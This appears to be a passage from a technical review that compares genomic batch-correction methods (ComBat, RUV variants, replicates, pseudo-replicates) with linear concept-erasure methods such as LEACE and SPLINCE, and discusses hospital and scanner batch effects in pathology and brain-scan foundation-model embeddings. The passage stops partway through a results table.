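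*Exogenous Sequences in Tumors and Immune Cells (Exotic)*, which describes a tool for measuring microbes in tumours, is a clearer example of protecting the label under study. The tool's developers used Voom-SNM to remove differences between sequencing centres and gave it cancer type as the variable to preserve. Nygaard and colleagues' warning therefore applies to any later comparison of cancer types in those data, though this doesn't make the developers' results wrong.

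### SPLINCE

SPLINCE applies the idea of a protected label to embeddings. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, the 2025 paper that introduced it, calls it SPLICE in one version. LEACE requires only that the edited embeddings have no covariance with the concept. SPLINCE adds a second constraint:

PΣxz = 0

PΣxy = Σxy

As before, P is the matrix that edits the embeddings and Σxz is their covariance with the concept. Σxy is their covariance with the task label. The first constraint erases the concept, and the second keeps the covariance with the task unchanged. Among all matrices that meet both constraints, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the embeddings least. No such matrix exists if the two covariances point in the same direction, because P would have to both remove and preserve that direction.

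The second constraint has a large effect on how much of the task covariance is kept. In one experiment, LEACE and SPLINCE each erased gender from biographies of professors and other people. In the training data, 90% of the professors were men and 90% of the others were women. LEACE kept only 7% of the squared length of the task covariance, while SPLINCE kept all of it.

However, SPLINCE preserves no information that LEACE removes. Both delete the same directions and differ only in how they arrange what is left, so an invertible linear map converts the output of one into the output of the other. The paper proves that a linear classifier refitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes identical predictions after either edit, provided its loss function has a unique minimum.

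The arrangement matters in two situations, one of which is refitting a classifier with regularisation. Regularisation discourages the classifier from using a weak signal because that requires large weights. SPLINCE enlarges the task signal, so smaller weights are enough. On test biographies in which gender and profession were uncorrelated, SPLINCE was more accurate than LEACE when the two were strongly correlated in the training data. This advantage disappeared as the regularisation was weakened. There was also no advantage on the full set of 28 professions, where both methods scored 81.6% after refitting.

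The other situation is a frozen network, whose later layers were trained on the original arrangement. The researchers tested this case on Llama language models with prompts such as "The plumber wanted that". Each profession had a stereotype score and a factual score. The factual score measures how strongly the word itself implies a man, as "waiter" does and "waitress" does not. They wanted to erase the stereotype and keep the factual information. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change for each one-point increase in one score, with the other held constant. A factor of 1 means no effect.

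| Model | Score | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| | Factual | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | Factual | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| | Factual | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE in all three models. But in both Llama 2 models, the effect rose well above its original value. When the researchers edited the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B instead of only the last, the effect reached 78.17, five times the original. An eraser that only preserved the model's use of factual gender should not have increased it.

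### Whether SPLINCE exaggerates the task signal

The paper does not connect this increase to batch correction, so the connection here is an inference from the two constraints. In the earlier two-number example, x1 is 2Z plus noise, x2 is Y plus noise, and Y and Z agree in 80% of inputs. Suppose a frozen classifier adds the two numbers to get a score. The table shows the average difference in each number between the task groups, and the separate effects of Y and Z on the score.

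| | Task difference in x1 | Task difference in x2 | Effect of Y on score | Effect of Z on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| LEACE | −0.15 | 0.59 | 0.69 | −0.41 |
| SPLINCE | 1.2 | 1 | 3.44 | −2.06 |

SPLINCE preserves both task differences, as its second constraint requires. But the difference of 1.2 in x1 came entirely from the concept, because inputs with Y = 1 usually have Z = 1 as well. After erasure, the concept can no longer supply that difference, so SPLINCE recreates it by enlarging what remains of the task signal. The effect of Y more than triples, and the effect of Z changes sign. On the data used to fit the eraser, the new effect is:

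effect of Y = Cov(score, Y) / (Var(Y) × (1 − ρ²))

The covariance in this formula includes Z's original contribution to the score, so if Z raised the score and correlates positively with Y, the effect of Y must increase.

The log-odds of "he" over "she" are a weighted sum of the numbers in Llama's final embedding, so the same algebra applies to an edit of the last layer. It explains the increase in the Llama 2 models and the stereotype factors below 1, which mean that a male stereotype now made "he" slightly less likely. But the formula holds only for the prompts used to fit the eraser, and the researchers measured the effects on other professions, chosen so that the two scores were uncorrelated. This difference may be why the factual effect fell in Llama 3 8B.

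The exaggeration is visible in an experiment with photographs. The researchers erased smiling from the raw pixels while protecting the presence of glasses, in data where the two labels agreed 90% of the time. SPLINCE darkened the glasses of people who were not smiling and lightened the area around the eyes of smiling people without glasses.

Nygaard and colleagues found a different problem with two-step correction, which gets the size of the group difference right on average but makes tests overstate the evidence for it. SPLINCE can make the task's effect too large, but it enlarges the accompanying noise by the same factor, so a refitted classifier has no more evidence than it would after LEACE. Like ordinary LEACE, SPLINCE can't add a new input's label to that input's embedding.

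To test how much of the preserved signal is real, a researcher could generate task labels that agree with the concept label Z in 80% of inputs but are otherwise random. The embeddings would then contain no information about the task except through the concept, so no task signal should survive erasure. In a finite sample, however, the embeddings' covariances with the task labels and with Z would point in slightly different directions by chance, and that difference would be enough for SPLINCE to preserve a spurious signal.

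Suppose x2 is pure noise and happens to have a covariance of 0.03 with the random labels and none with Z, which could easily occur by chance in a sample of about 280 inputs. LEACE would leave a task difference of 0.12 in x2 and none in x1. SPLINCE would replace x1 with ten times x2 to preserve the original difference of 1.2. The covariance would look perfectly preserved, but the edited embedding would contain only noise, so the difference would average zero on new inputs.

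The SPLINCE paper does not report a random-label test. To run one on Llama, researchers could replace the factual scores with random ones that have the same correlation with the stereotype scores, refit SPLINCE, and measure the effect of the random scores both on the prompts used for fitting and on new professions. If the effect also rose on new professions, the gains in the Llama 2 models would be weak evidence that SPLINCE had preserved factual gender.

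Preserving a different direction might avoid the exaggeration, since the paper notes that SPLINCE can protect any direction that differs from the concept's. Pont and Garth describe a weaker constraint that preserves only the length of the task covariance, but that length also includes the concept's contribution. A better candidate is the covariance with the task among inputs that share a concept label. In the two-number example, this covariance lies entirely along x2. Preserving its direction would keep the effect of Y on the score at its original value of 1, although the effect of Z would still be −0.6. As with the two-way model, estimating this covariance requires inputs in which the task and concept labels disagree.

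## Control genes, replicates and their counterparts in neural networks

Protecting the wanted signal requires its label, and using that label can distort the result. RUV ("remove unwanted variation") methods instead estimate the nuisance from measurements in which the wanted signal is absent or constant. These can be control genes, which the disease does not affect, or replicates, which are repeated measurements of the same biological material.

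### Control genes and RUV-2

RUV uses the same equation as the two-way model, X = YB + ZC + noise, but the columns of Z are now hidden factors, as in SVA, and C holds each gene's sensitivity to them. RUV-2, which Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed published in 2012, relies on control genes. B is zero for these genes, so their readings contain only ZC and noise. The method has three steps:

1. Take the readings of the control genes.
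2. Find the k patterns across samples that account for most of the variation in these readings. These patterns are the estimate of Z.
3. For every gene, fit a model that includes both Y and the estimated Z.

An invented example has one control gene and one gene of interest:

| Sample | Disease (Y) | Control gene | Gene of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
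| 4 | 1 | 12 | 7 |

Within each group, the gene of interest rises by 3 whenever the control gene rises by 1. In the diseased samples, the control gene averages 1 unit higher and the gene of interest averages 4 units higher. The nuisance therefore accounts for 3 of those 4 units, and the disease accounts for the other 1.

Step 3 estimates each gene's sensitivity to the nuisance separately, so the method allows the nuisance to affect the two genes by different amounts. Risso, Ngai and colleagues (2014) adapted RUV-2 to sequencing counts, under the name RUVg, in *Normalization of RNA-seq data using factor analysis of control genes or samples*. They consider this separate estimation the method's main advantage over methods that apply the same adjustment to every gene.

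It is a disadvantage under complete confounding. Suppose the control gene reads 10 and the gene of interest reads 0 in both healthy samples, while in both diseased samples they read 11 and 4. The control gene still shows that the nuisance is 1 unit higher in the diseased samples, but the data don't show how strongly the nuisance affects the gene of interest. Risso and colleagues say that RUVg should still work when all treated samples are in one batch and all untreated samples in another, provided the control genes are reliable. The example shows that the nuisance must also vary within a group, or the analyst must assume something about how strongly it affects each gene.

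### Replicates

A replicate can supply the missing sensitivity. If the laboratory processes a healthy sample again alongside the diseased ones, its readings change from 10 and 0 to 11 and 3. The disease can't have caused this change, so the gene of interest has a sensitivity of 3, and the disease effect is 4 − 3 = 1.

RUV-III, which Molania, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues (2019) introduced in *A new normalization for Nanostring nCounter gene expression data*, combines replicates with control genes:

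1. Within each set of replicates, subtract the set's average from every member, so that the shared biology cancels.
2. Find the k main patterns across genes in what remains. These are the estimate of C.
3. Use C and the control genes' readings to estimate Z for every sample.
4. Subtract the estimated ZC from the data.

RUVs, an earlier version by Risso and colleagues, has the same first three steps but then includes Z in a statistical model that re-estimates the sensitivities.

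*Correcting gene expression data when neither the unwanted variation nor the factor of interest…* (Jacob, Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed, 2015) compared several methods on simulated data with 100 samples and 10,000 genes. None of the RUV methods received Y. "Naive" RUV-2 subtracts everything Z predicts, and a "shrunken" version uses a penalty to subtract less. The paper's replicate method, a close relative of RUV-III, also used ten extra samples measured twice. The good controls were 100 genes that did not respond to Y, and the poor controls were all the other genes. In the table, 0 is a perfect correction, and replacing every reading with zero would score 1.

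| Correction | Z and Y nearly independent | Z and Y strongly correlated | Z and Y identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| ComBat | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Naive RUV-2, good controls | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Naive RUV-2, poor controls | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Shrunken RUV, good controls | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Shrunken RUV, poor controls | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Replicates, good controls | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
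| Replicates, poor controls | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

With poor controls, naive RUV-2 did worse than no correction even when Z and Y were nearly independent, because the patterns it removed included Y. When Z and Y were identical, even good controls did not help it. Only the replicate method was unaffected by confounding. The shrunken version was nearly unaffected, but Jacob and colleagues gave each method the settings used to generate the data, which a real analyst would not know.

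The shrunken version is still vulnerable to confounding. Freytag, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic noise degrades gene co-expression signals but can be corrected*, used it to estimate which genes rise and fall together. In one simulation, it reduced the share of gene pairs whose correlation had the wrong sign from 48% to under 1%. When they made the nuisance correlate with the wanted signal, the share left after correction was 8.3% at an average correlation of 0.11 and 27.7% at 0.23.

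### Placing the replicates

Replicates help only if each set includes measurements from different batches. Peixoto, Risso and colleagues (2015), in *How data analysis affects power, reproducibility and biological insight of RNA-seq studies*, warn that RUVs fails under perfect confounding. This seems to contradict the simulation, but the replicates were different. Peixoto and colleagues used different animals from the same treatment group as replicates, so if each group had its own batch, no replicate set would include both batches. In the simulation, the two measurements of each extra sample had different values of Z.

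Not every pair of batches needs its own replicates. If one sample is measured in batches 1 and 2 and another in batches 2 and 3, adding the two differences gives the difference between batches 1 and 3, though with more error. Molania and colleagues recommend replicating at least 10% of samples, with at least one replicate in each cartridge (the group of samples their instrument processes together). They reanalysed a study of immune cells with 1,788 measurements from 2012 and 2013, in which all 46 duplicated samples dated from 2013. RUV-III largely removed the technical differences between experimental conditions, but not the difference between the years.

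A laboratory can also include one reference sample in every batch. *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies using a reference-material-based ratio method* describes the simplest way to use one, which is to subtract the reference sample's average log reading from all the other log readings in the batch. This works even under complete confounding if the batch affects the reference sample and the study samples equally.

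### Pseudo-replicates

Many existing data sets have no suitable replicates, and some nuisances do not vary between replicates. For example, a tumour sample also contains healthy cells, and the proportion is the same however many times a laboratory measures the sample. Molania, Foroutan and colleagues (2022), in *Removing unwanted variation from large-scale RNA sequencing data with PRPS*, therefore build substitutes called pseudo-replicates of pseudo-samples (PRPS):

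1. Group samples that have similar biology and a similar level of the nuisance.
2. Average each group to make a pseudo-sample.
3. Treat pseudo-samples with the same biology but different levels of the nuisance as replicates in RUV-III.

The researchers applied PRPS to 176 rectal cancer samples, in which the number of sequencing reads differed greatly between 2010 and later years. The corrected data separated the four known subtypes of the disease more clearly than the standard versions. This test was partly circular, because the researchers used subtypes both to build the pseudo-replicates and to judge the result. The standard data provide stronger support, because the subtypes formed similar clusters there when the researchers analysed each period separately.

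In *Removal of unwanted variation in pseudobulk analysis of single-cell RNA sequencing data*, Prieto León, De Troyer and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to pseudobulk data, in which analysts add up the counts of all cells of one type from one sample. To make each pseudo-sample, their method randomly draws cells, with replacement, from a group with the same cell type, disease status, ethnicity and batch, then adds up their counts. It therefore needs fewer original samples than PRPS.

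They tested it on blood cells from people with lupus and healthy people, processed in four batches, two of which contained only healthy people. Without batch correction, 1,727 genes in one type of T cell appeared to differ between patients and healthy people. Of these, 1,012 also differed between batches in a separate set of healthy people. RUV-III with 880 pseudo-samples detected 82 of 100 genes associated with lupus in earlier work, the same number as a model that included the batch. In simulations with confounding, RUV-III kept the false discovery rate closer to the target than the batch model did when that model omitted a relevant interaction with ethnicity, but the two performed similarly when the model included it.

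However, drawing more cells does not add more donors. If a group has only one donor in each batch, the difference between its pseudo-samples includes every real difference between those two donors, and RUV-III will treat all of it as unwanted variation.

### Choosing control genes

RUV-2 depends entirely on its control genes, and researchers disagree about how to choose them. Housekeeping genes, which every cell needs for basic functions, are the traditional choice, but their expression can change with the biology being studied. In the immune-cell study, cells treated for 48 hours had higher raw readings than cells treated for 4 hours, but lower readings after the original team's normalisation. Molania and colleagues attribute this reversal to housekeeping genes whose expression differed between the conditions.

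Spike-ins are synthetic RNA molecules that a laboratory adds to each sample in a known amount. No disease can change their production, but they miss any nuisance that arose before the laboratory added them. Their readings can also depend on biology, because they share the sequencing machine's capacity with the sample's own RNA:

- In Risso and colleagues' zebrafish data, spike-ins took up a consistently larger share of the reads in treated samples than in untreated ones.
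- In *Batch effects and the effective design of single-cell gene expression studies*, differences between the three cell donors explained much of the variation in spike-in counts.

Spike-ins can still be useful when most genes change together. In *A complete statistical model for calibration of RNA-seq counts using external spike-ins*, Athanasiadou, Neymotin and colleagues (2019) added the same amount of spike-ins to equal numbers of yeast cells growing at different rates, and used them to detect an overall increase in gene expression. In *Transcriptome-wide profiling of acute stress induced changes in ribosome occupancy level using external standards*, RUVg with spike-ins preserved an expected overall shift, while a standard method that rescales each sample produced many false positives.

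With too few controls, a correction can also miss part of the nuisance variation. Fachrul, Méric and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing and removing the effect of unwanted technical variations in microbiome data*, studied gut microbes from two pigs under different storage and laboratory conditions. RUV methods did worst when their only controls were eight species added to the samples, and best when the controls also included species whose abundance had been stable in the data.

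Analysts often choose such "empirical" controls from the data they want to correct. *Transcriptome analysis of human brain tissue*, a study of Rett syndrome, compared six patients with six other people, discarded the 5,000 genes that differed most and used the rest as controls. This is circular, because the first comparison is affected by the same nuisance variation that the controls are supposed to measure. If batch and disease are confounded, genes with a strong batch effect appear to respond to the disease, so the analyst discards the most informative controls. A gene that the disease raises by 3 and the batch lowers by 3 appears stable, so the analyst keeps it as a control.

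Controls from an independent experiment avoid this, unless both experiments have the same confounding. Peixoto and colleagues studied gene expression in mice after fear conditioning and took 625 control genes from an earlier study of the same conditions. With RUVs, the share of known memory-related genes they detected rose from 60% to 94%.

### Whether a control only needs to work

Molania and colleagues hold that no control gene is perfect, so an analyst should check whether a set of controls improves the results. They often use every gene as a control in RUV-III. This worked in a study of bowel disease but failed in the immune-cell study, where they instead used nine genes that had been stable in separate microarray data.

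RUV-III estimates Z by comparing each sample's readings with the sensitivities C. The disease biases this estimate only if its effects on the genes correlate with their sensitivities, so using all genes should work when they don't. Suppose two genes have sensitivities of 1 and −1. If the disease raises both by 2, its contributions to the estimate cancel. If it raises the first by 2 and lowers the second by 2, its effect is identical to two units of nuisance, and the correction removes it completely. Jacob and colleagues' simulation drew the disease effects and the sensitivities independently, which helps explain why poor controls did no harm there. In real data the two may correlate, since stress, for example, can be both a symptom of disease and a result of poor sample handling.

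The pragmatic approach also needs a standard that the analyst did not use to make the correction. *Multiple sclerosis risk variants regulate gene expression in innate and adaptive immune cells* used 575 housekeeping genes as controls and compared versions of RUV by how many of 193 previously reported genetic effects each recovered. Without such a standard, choosing between plausible sets of control genes can be hard. Prieto León and colleagues tried two published sets of stable genes on the lupus data. In one type of T cell, one set gave 127 significant genes that no other analysis found, and the other gave 112. They conclude that at least one set was unsuitable.

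### Removing too many factors

The analyst must also choose k, the number of factors to remove. Jacob and colleagues corrected 84 brain samples and tested whether clustering could then separate men from women, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (no better than random groups). The uncorrected data scored above 0.95. Naive RUV-2 improved on this when it removed 20 factors, but it scored 0.99 when it removed 40, which is nearly half of the dimensions along which 84 samples can vary. With the shrunken version, the samples grouped by sex at some penalty strengths and by brain region at others.

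Software can estimate k, but Gagnon-Bartsch warns in the manual *Detect and Remove Unwanted Variation using Negative Controls* that the estimate is often a poor choice for RUV-2. Removing more unwanted variation can also remove more of the biological signal. In the pig data, RUVg made repeated samples from the same pig more uniform than any other method, but it erased the difference between the pigs. On a scale from −1 to 1, their separation was −0.009 after RUVg and 0.75 after a version of RUV-III. The comparison favours RUV-III because it was given information about which samples came from which pig.

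### Paired texts as replicates

None of these studies involved neural networks, so applying their methods to concept erasure is an inference from the mathematics. Control genes transfer poorly because the columns of an embedding matrix have no labels, and any of them may respond to both the concept and the task. Features from a sparse autoencoder are better candidates because researchers can label them. A researcher could estimate a document's source from features that seem to respond to source but not to topic. But researchers infer these labels from the texts that activate each feature, so a feature labeled as responding to source may also respond weakly to topic, much as a housekeeping gene may respond to disease. Anthropic's tests used random features for comparison edits, not to estimate a nuisance.

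Replicates transfer to neural networks much better. The closest equivalent is a pair of texts that differ only in the concept, such as an original biography and its rewritten version described earlier. RUV-III uses replicates to estimate C, the amount by which the nuisance shifts each column, which for an embedding is the concept direction.

If every column serves as a control, RUV-III becomes:

corrected X = X (I − Ĉᵀ(ĈĈᵀ)⁻¹Ĉ)

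This is a projection that deletes the directions in Ĉ, the estimate of C. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction in word vectors using steps that correspond to the first two of RUV-III. They took ten pairs such as "she" and "he", subtracted each pair's average and found the main pattern in what remained.

Using only some columns as controls deletes the same directions as an ordinary projection but arranges the remaining information differently. Suppose the concept raises x1 by 2 and x2 by 1, while the task raises only x2, by 1. After an ordinary projection, the task changes x1 by −0.4 and x2 by 0.8. If x1 is the only control, the task changes x1 by 0 and x2 by 1, as it did originally. As with LEACE and SPLINCE, the arrangement can affect a frozen network but not a classifier refitted without regularisation. Reliable control features could therefore help even when paired texts have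 already identified the concept direction.

### When a pair changes more than the concept

Two texts can differ by a single word and still differ in more than the concept:

- *Names.* Replacing "Mary" with "John" may also change the person's apparent age or background, or how common the name is in the training data.
- *Plausibility.* Changing "she gave birth" to "he gave birth" makes the text unusual, and the embedding may reflect that.
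- *Grammar.* In Spanish, changing a person's gender can also change articles and adjectives throughout a sentence.
- *Meaning.* In the contradiction task that Kumar and colleagues studied, removing "never" can turn a contradiction into an agreement. The concept then cannot change without changing the task label.

The bookshelf sentences that skewed safety tests of GLM-5 show that even a trivial contrast can affect behaviour unexpectedly. Averaging many pairs cancels side effects that vary from pair to pair, but not those that all the pairs share. If every male name in the pairs is rarer than its female counterpart, the estimated direction will combine gender with rarity.

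Researchers could check for this with control pairs, which change the suspected side effect but not the concept. For example, they could replace common women's names with rare ones. If the resulting direction overlaps with the gender direction, they should match the names by frequency and estimate the gender direction again.

Very simple texts, such as "This is Mary" and "This is John", are easy to control, but they resemble spike-ins because they lack most of what a real document contains. A direction estimated from them may miss how a network represents gender over several paragraphs. Rewritten versions of real biographies are closer to replicates of real tissue.

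### Pseudo-replicates for embeddings

Some texts have no natural counterpart. A senator's tweet and a bill summary differ in length, purpose and detail, so rewriting one as the other would change much more than the source. Researchers could instead follow PRPS and, for each topic, average the embeddings of all tweets and of all bill summaries separately. The difference between the two averages estimates the effect of the source within that topic, and within-group erasure uses the same difference.

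These averages share the weaknesses of PRPS. If the tweets about health mostly concern vaccines and the bills mostly concern insurance, the difference between their averages includes a difference in content. If a classifier assigned the topics partly by writing style, the groups would depend on the source.

For gender in biographies, rewritten pairs and pseudo-replicates can give different directions. Rewritten pairs leave out indirect clues to gender, such as the mentions of teaching in the earlier example, but the difference between the average female nurse and the average male nurse would include them. Researchers who regard teaching as content should use rewritten pairs, while those who want to remove indirect clues should use pseudo-replicates.

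Either approach can produce many directions, and the later ones increasingly reflect the particular texts used. Molania and colleagues test RUV-III on each replicate pair after running it without the information that the two samples match. Researchers could similarly set some text pairs aside and delete another direction only if doing so brings the paired texts closer together than deleting a random direction would.

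## Batch correction applied to the embeddings of foundation models

A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data so that others can reuse its embeddings for many tasks. When the data are tissue images or brain scans, the embeddings contain batch effects in the original sense, because hospitals prepare and scan their samples differently. Researchers have tried to remove these effects with ComBat and methods that change the network or its input. In this work, Z is the hospital or scanner, and Y is usually a diagnosis or tissue type.

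### Why pretraining keeps the batch

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, explain why a network trained on images from many hospitals does not learn to ignore which hospital an image came from. Self-supervised training, which needs no labels, is designed to capture any differences in the data, including technical ones.

Encoding batch effects helps a network perform two common training tasks. In masked autoencoding, a network predicts the hidden parts of an input from the visible parts. The hidden part of a tissue image has the same stain as the rest, so encoding the stain reduces the error. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give two views of one input similar embeddings and to separate them from those of other inputs. The stain helps too, because both views share it and many other images do not. Training on images from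 more hospitals does not make the stain less useful. By the same reasoning, a network that learns to predict hidden gene readings in single cells benefits from encoding the batch, unless it receives the batch label separately, as scVI's decoder does.

The 2026 benchmark covered 20 pathology models and images from 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute that co-led the work, the hospital an image came from could be identified from the embeddings with 88–98% accuracy.

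### Distances between tissue images

In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on lymph node images from two Dutch hospitals and lung cancer images from five sites. Linear probes on the models' embeddings identified the hospital almost perfectly for the lymph node images, and with over 90% accuracy for most models on the lung images.

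For four of the models, the team chose a random tumour patch (a small square of a slide) and measured its distance to 11,000 other patches, half tumour and half normal. Within the same slide, tumour patches were closer than normal ones. But tumour patches from the other hospital were about as far away as normal patches from the same hospital. A search for similar cases could therefore return healthy tissue with a similar stain before a matching tumour from the other hospital.

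Stain normalisation, the usual remedy, adjusts the colours of an image before the network processes it. After normalisation, linear probes could still identify the hospital an image came from, with over 97% accuracy for most models on the lymph node images and over 80% on the lung images.

The team then trained linear classifiers to detect tumours in 30,000 lymph node patches, while varying the correlation between tumour and hospital. In the test set, all the tumour patches came from one hospital and all the normal patches from the other. Classifiers trained on balanced data were more than 90% accurate. When the hospitals were completely reversed in the training data, accuracy fell below chance, and stain normalisation did not bring it back to chance. Accuracy had already dropped markedly when 83% of the training patches followed this reversed pattern. The 5,000 patches that broke the pattern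 came from only two slides, so they gave the classifiers much less independent evidence than 5,000 unrelated patches would have.

Kömen and colleagues found hospital information in many principal components and concluded that removing it would be difficult. However, LEACE would need to delete only four directions to make the average embeddings of five hospitals match. The hospital information that remains after that is harder to remove.

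### ComBat on pathology embeddings

Murchan, Ó Broin and colleagues (2024), in *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications*, applied ComBat to three networks' embeddings of colon and stomach cancer images. They gave it the hospital labels but no clinical labels. Before correction, a nonlinear classifier identified the hospital with an AUROC of at least 0.955 in all six combinations of network and cancer. After correction, the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.59 in five combinations but 0.887 in the sixth. The sixth used a network trained on everyday photographs, and Murchan and colleagues suggest that its batch effects may lie in interactions between embedding dimensions, which ComBat does not correct.

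The next table shows how well classifiers predicted other attributes from one network's colon cancer embeddings. MSI (microsatellite instability) is a genetic feature of tumours that helps doctors choose a treatment, and the other genetic attributes are mutations.

| Target | Associated with hospital | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes | 0.835 | 0.471 |
| *RNF43* | Yes | 0.642 | 0.538 |
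| *KRAS* | Yes | 0.598 | 0.521 |
| *TP53* | Yes | 0.686 | 0.680 |
| MSI | No | 0.667 | 0.669 |
| *BRAF* | No | 0.728 | 0.741 |

Murchan and colleagues interpret the losses as a sign that the correction removed a shortcut, in which a classifier identifies the hospital and predicts the attribute from it. Overcorrection could produce the same pattern, because ComBat without clinical labels also removes real differences between the hospitals' patients. Only the drop for race was statistically significant.

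Data from elsewhere can help separate the two explanations, since a shortcut based on the original hospitals should not work on new patients. Murchan and colleagues used embeddings from a second network to test their classifiers on a separate group of 104 patients. The AUROC for *KRAS* fell from 0.603 without ComBat to 0.522 with it, which may reflect a loss of real signal. It also fell for MSI, from 0.853 to 0.815, but rose for *BRAF*, from 0.622 to 0.691. The margins of error exceed 0.1, so these results do not establish whether correction helped or harmed predictions for new patients.

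In a larger experiment, ComBat lowered accuracy more often than it raised it. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, trained classifiers on embeddings from six pathology models, using four data sets with two hospitals each. They varied the correlation between diagnosis and hospital from 0 to 1 in the training data, kept it at 0 in the test data, and averaged the accuracy across this range. ComBat lowered this average in 34 of 48 configurations and raised it in 14, with a mean change of −0.63 percentage points.

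ComBat raised the score in 9 of 12 configurations on lymph node images, by up to 7.8 points, but lowered it in 11 of 12 on breast cancer images, by up to 8.5 points. CONCH and KEEP, two models trained on images paired with text, lost the most on the breast images. Before correction, they scored between 86 and 91, compared with 59 to 67 for the other four models, so they had apparently relied little on the hospital. This resembles the earlier example of centring batches with no technical differences, where the correction has little to remove except the wanted signal.

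### Brain scans

*Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (Tao, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compares the embeddings of two models of brain activity, BrainLM and SwiFT, with functional network connectivity (FNC), a handcrafted alternative that lists the correlations in activity between pairs of brain regions. Each of the three data sets includes healthy people and people with one condition: schizophrenia (FBIRN, 7 sites), attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD-200, 9 sites) or autism (ABIDE I, 17 sites).

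The table gives the percentage of people whose site or diagnosis a classifier predicted correctly, before and after ComBat. The linear classifier is logistic regression, and the nonlinear one is a support vector machine whose boundaries can be curved.

| Data set | Features | Site, linear | Site, nonlinear | Diagnosis, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBIRN | FNC | 34 → 9 | 34 → 21 | 74 → 73 |
| | BrainLM | 55 → 18 | 51 → 54 | 48 → 54 |
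| | SwiFT | 44 → 14 | 44 → 22 | 65 → 66 |
| ADHD-200 | FNC | 74 → 20 | 69 → 35 | 66 → 64 |
| | BrainLM | 94 → 27 | 90 → 64 | 65 → 65 |
| | SwiFT | 89 → 31 | 85 → 52 | 70 → 60 |
| ABIDE I | FNC | 67 → 13 | 66 → 34 | 64 → 61 |
| | BrainLM | 84 → 17 | 61 → 67 | 52 → 54 |
| | SwiFT | 89 → 14 | 84 → 37 | 48 → 53 |

Before correction, a linear classifier identified the site more accurately from either model's embeddings than from FNC in all three data sets. For diagnosis, FNC was better on FBIRN and ABIDE I, but SwiFT was slightly better on ADHD-200.

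After ComBat, the linear classifier was at most about as accurate as always guessing the largest site, which would be right for 19% of people in FBIRN, 28% in ADHD-200 and 17% in ABIDE I. The nonlinear classifier could still use BrainLM's embeddings to identify the site of more than half the people in every data set. ComBat matches each dimension's average and spread across sites, but not how the dimensions vary together. If two dimensions rise together at one site and move in opposite directions at another, a nonlinear classifier can tell the sites apart even if each dimension has the same average and spread at both.

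Tao and colleagues conclude that ComBat left diagnosis prediction essentially unaffected. This is weak evidence that ComBat preserved diagnostic signal, because there was often little signal to preserve. Before correction, BrainLM's accuracy was close to that of always guessing the same label in all three data sets.

In the table, diagnosis accuracy fell most for SwiFT on ADHD-200, from 70% to 60%. This was the only data set where diagnosis was clearly associated with site, and two of its nine sites had scanned only healthy people. Guessing the diagnosis from site alone would be correct 67% of the time, compared with 64% for always answering "healthy". SwiFT's original 70% may therefore have come largely from site information, but it is impossible to tell from the accuracies how much of the drop came from removing this shortcut and how much from removing real signal. In FBIRN, where the sites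 had similar shares of patients, SwiFT's accuracy barely changed.

Another experiment shows how much such a shortcut can inflate accuracy. A classifier trained and tested on SwiFT embeddings from a single ADHD-200 site distinguished patients from healthy people with 77% accuracy at one site and 72% at another. When the researchers took healthy people only from one of these sites and patients only from the other, accuracy rose to 100%.

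ComBat also made the embeddings worse at predicting the strength of slow activity in each brain region. For BrainLM, the share of variance explained fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in FBIRN and from 0.80 to 0.51 in ABIDE I. Tao and colleagues attribute the high original values mainly to scanner differences. Scanners can affect both the embeddings and the measured activity, so some drop is expected even if no biological information is lost. Measuring prediction accuracy within each site before correction would show how much of the original accuracy came from differences between sites.

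### Describing images in words

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, try to keep the hospital out of the embedding from the start. Their method, GLMP, passes each image through a written description:

1. Group the patches of a slide into ten clusters, using an existing pathology model.
2. Show representative patches to the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro and ask it to describe the cells and tissue, but not the stain or brightness.
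3. Convert each description into an embedding with a text encoder.
4. Give each patch a weighted average of these embeddings, according to how closely it resembles each cluster.

On lymph node images from two hospitals, a linear probe identified the hospital with 62% accuracy from GLMP's embeddings, compared with more than 99% for each of the seven pathology models tested. On lung cancer images from three sites, accuracy with GLMP's embeddings was 47.5%, where chance is 33%. When the researchers also prompted for a description of the stain, the hospital became much easier to predict, which supports their view that the prompt acts as a filter.

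They also repeated the reversed-association test from the 2024 comparison. On the lymph node images, GLMP's tumour detection stayed nearly perfect even after training on completely confounded data, while the AUROC of the pathology models fell close to zero without stain normalisation. This is consistent with the earlier proof about complete confounding, because the prompt adds outside knowledge about which features are biological.

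The filter also removes some useful detail. The table compares GLMP's AUROC for detecting tumours with that of the best pathology model in each column.

| | Lymph node, same hospitals | Lymph node, new hospital | Lung, same hospitals | Lung, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLMP | 0.965 | 0.971 | 0.882 | 0.891 |
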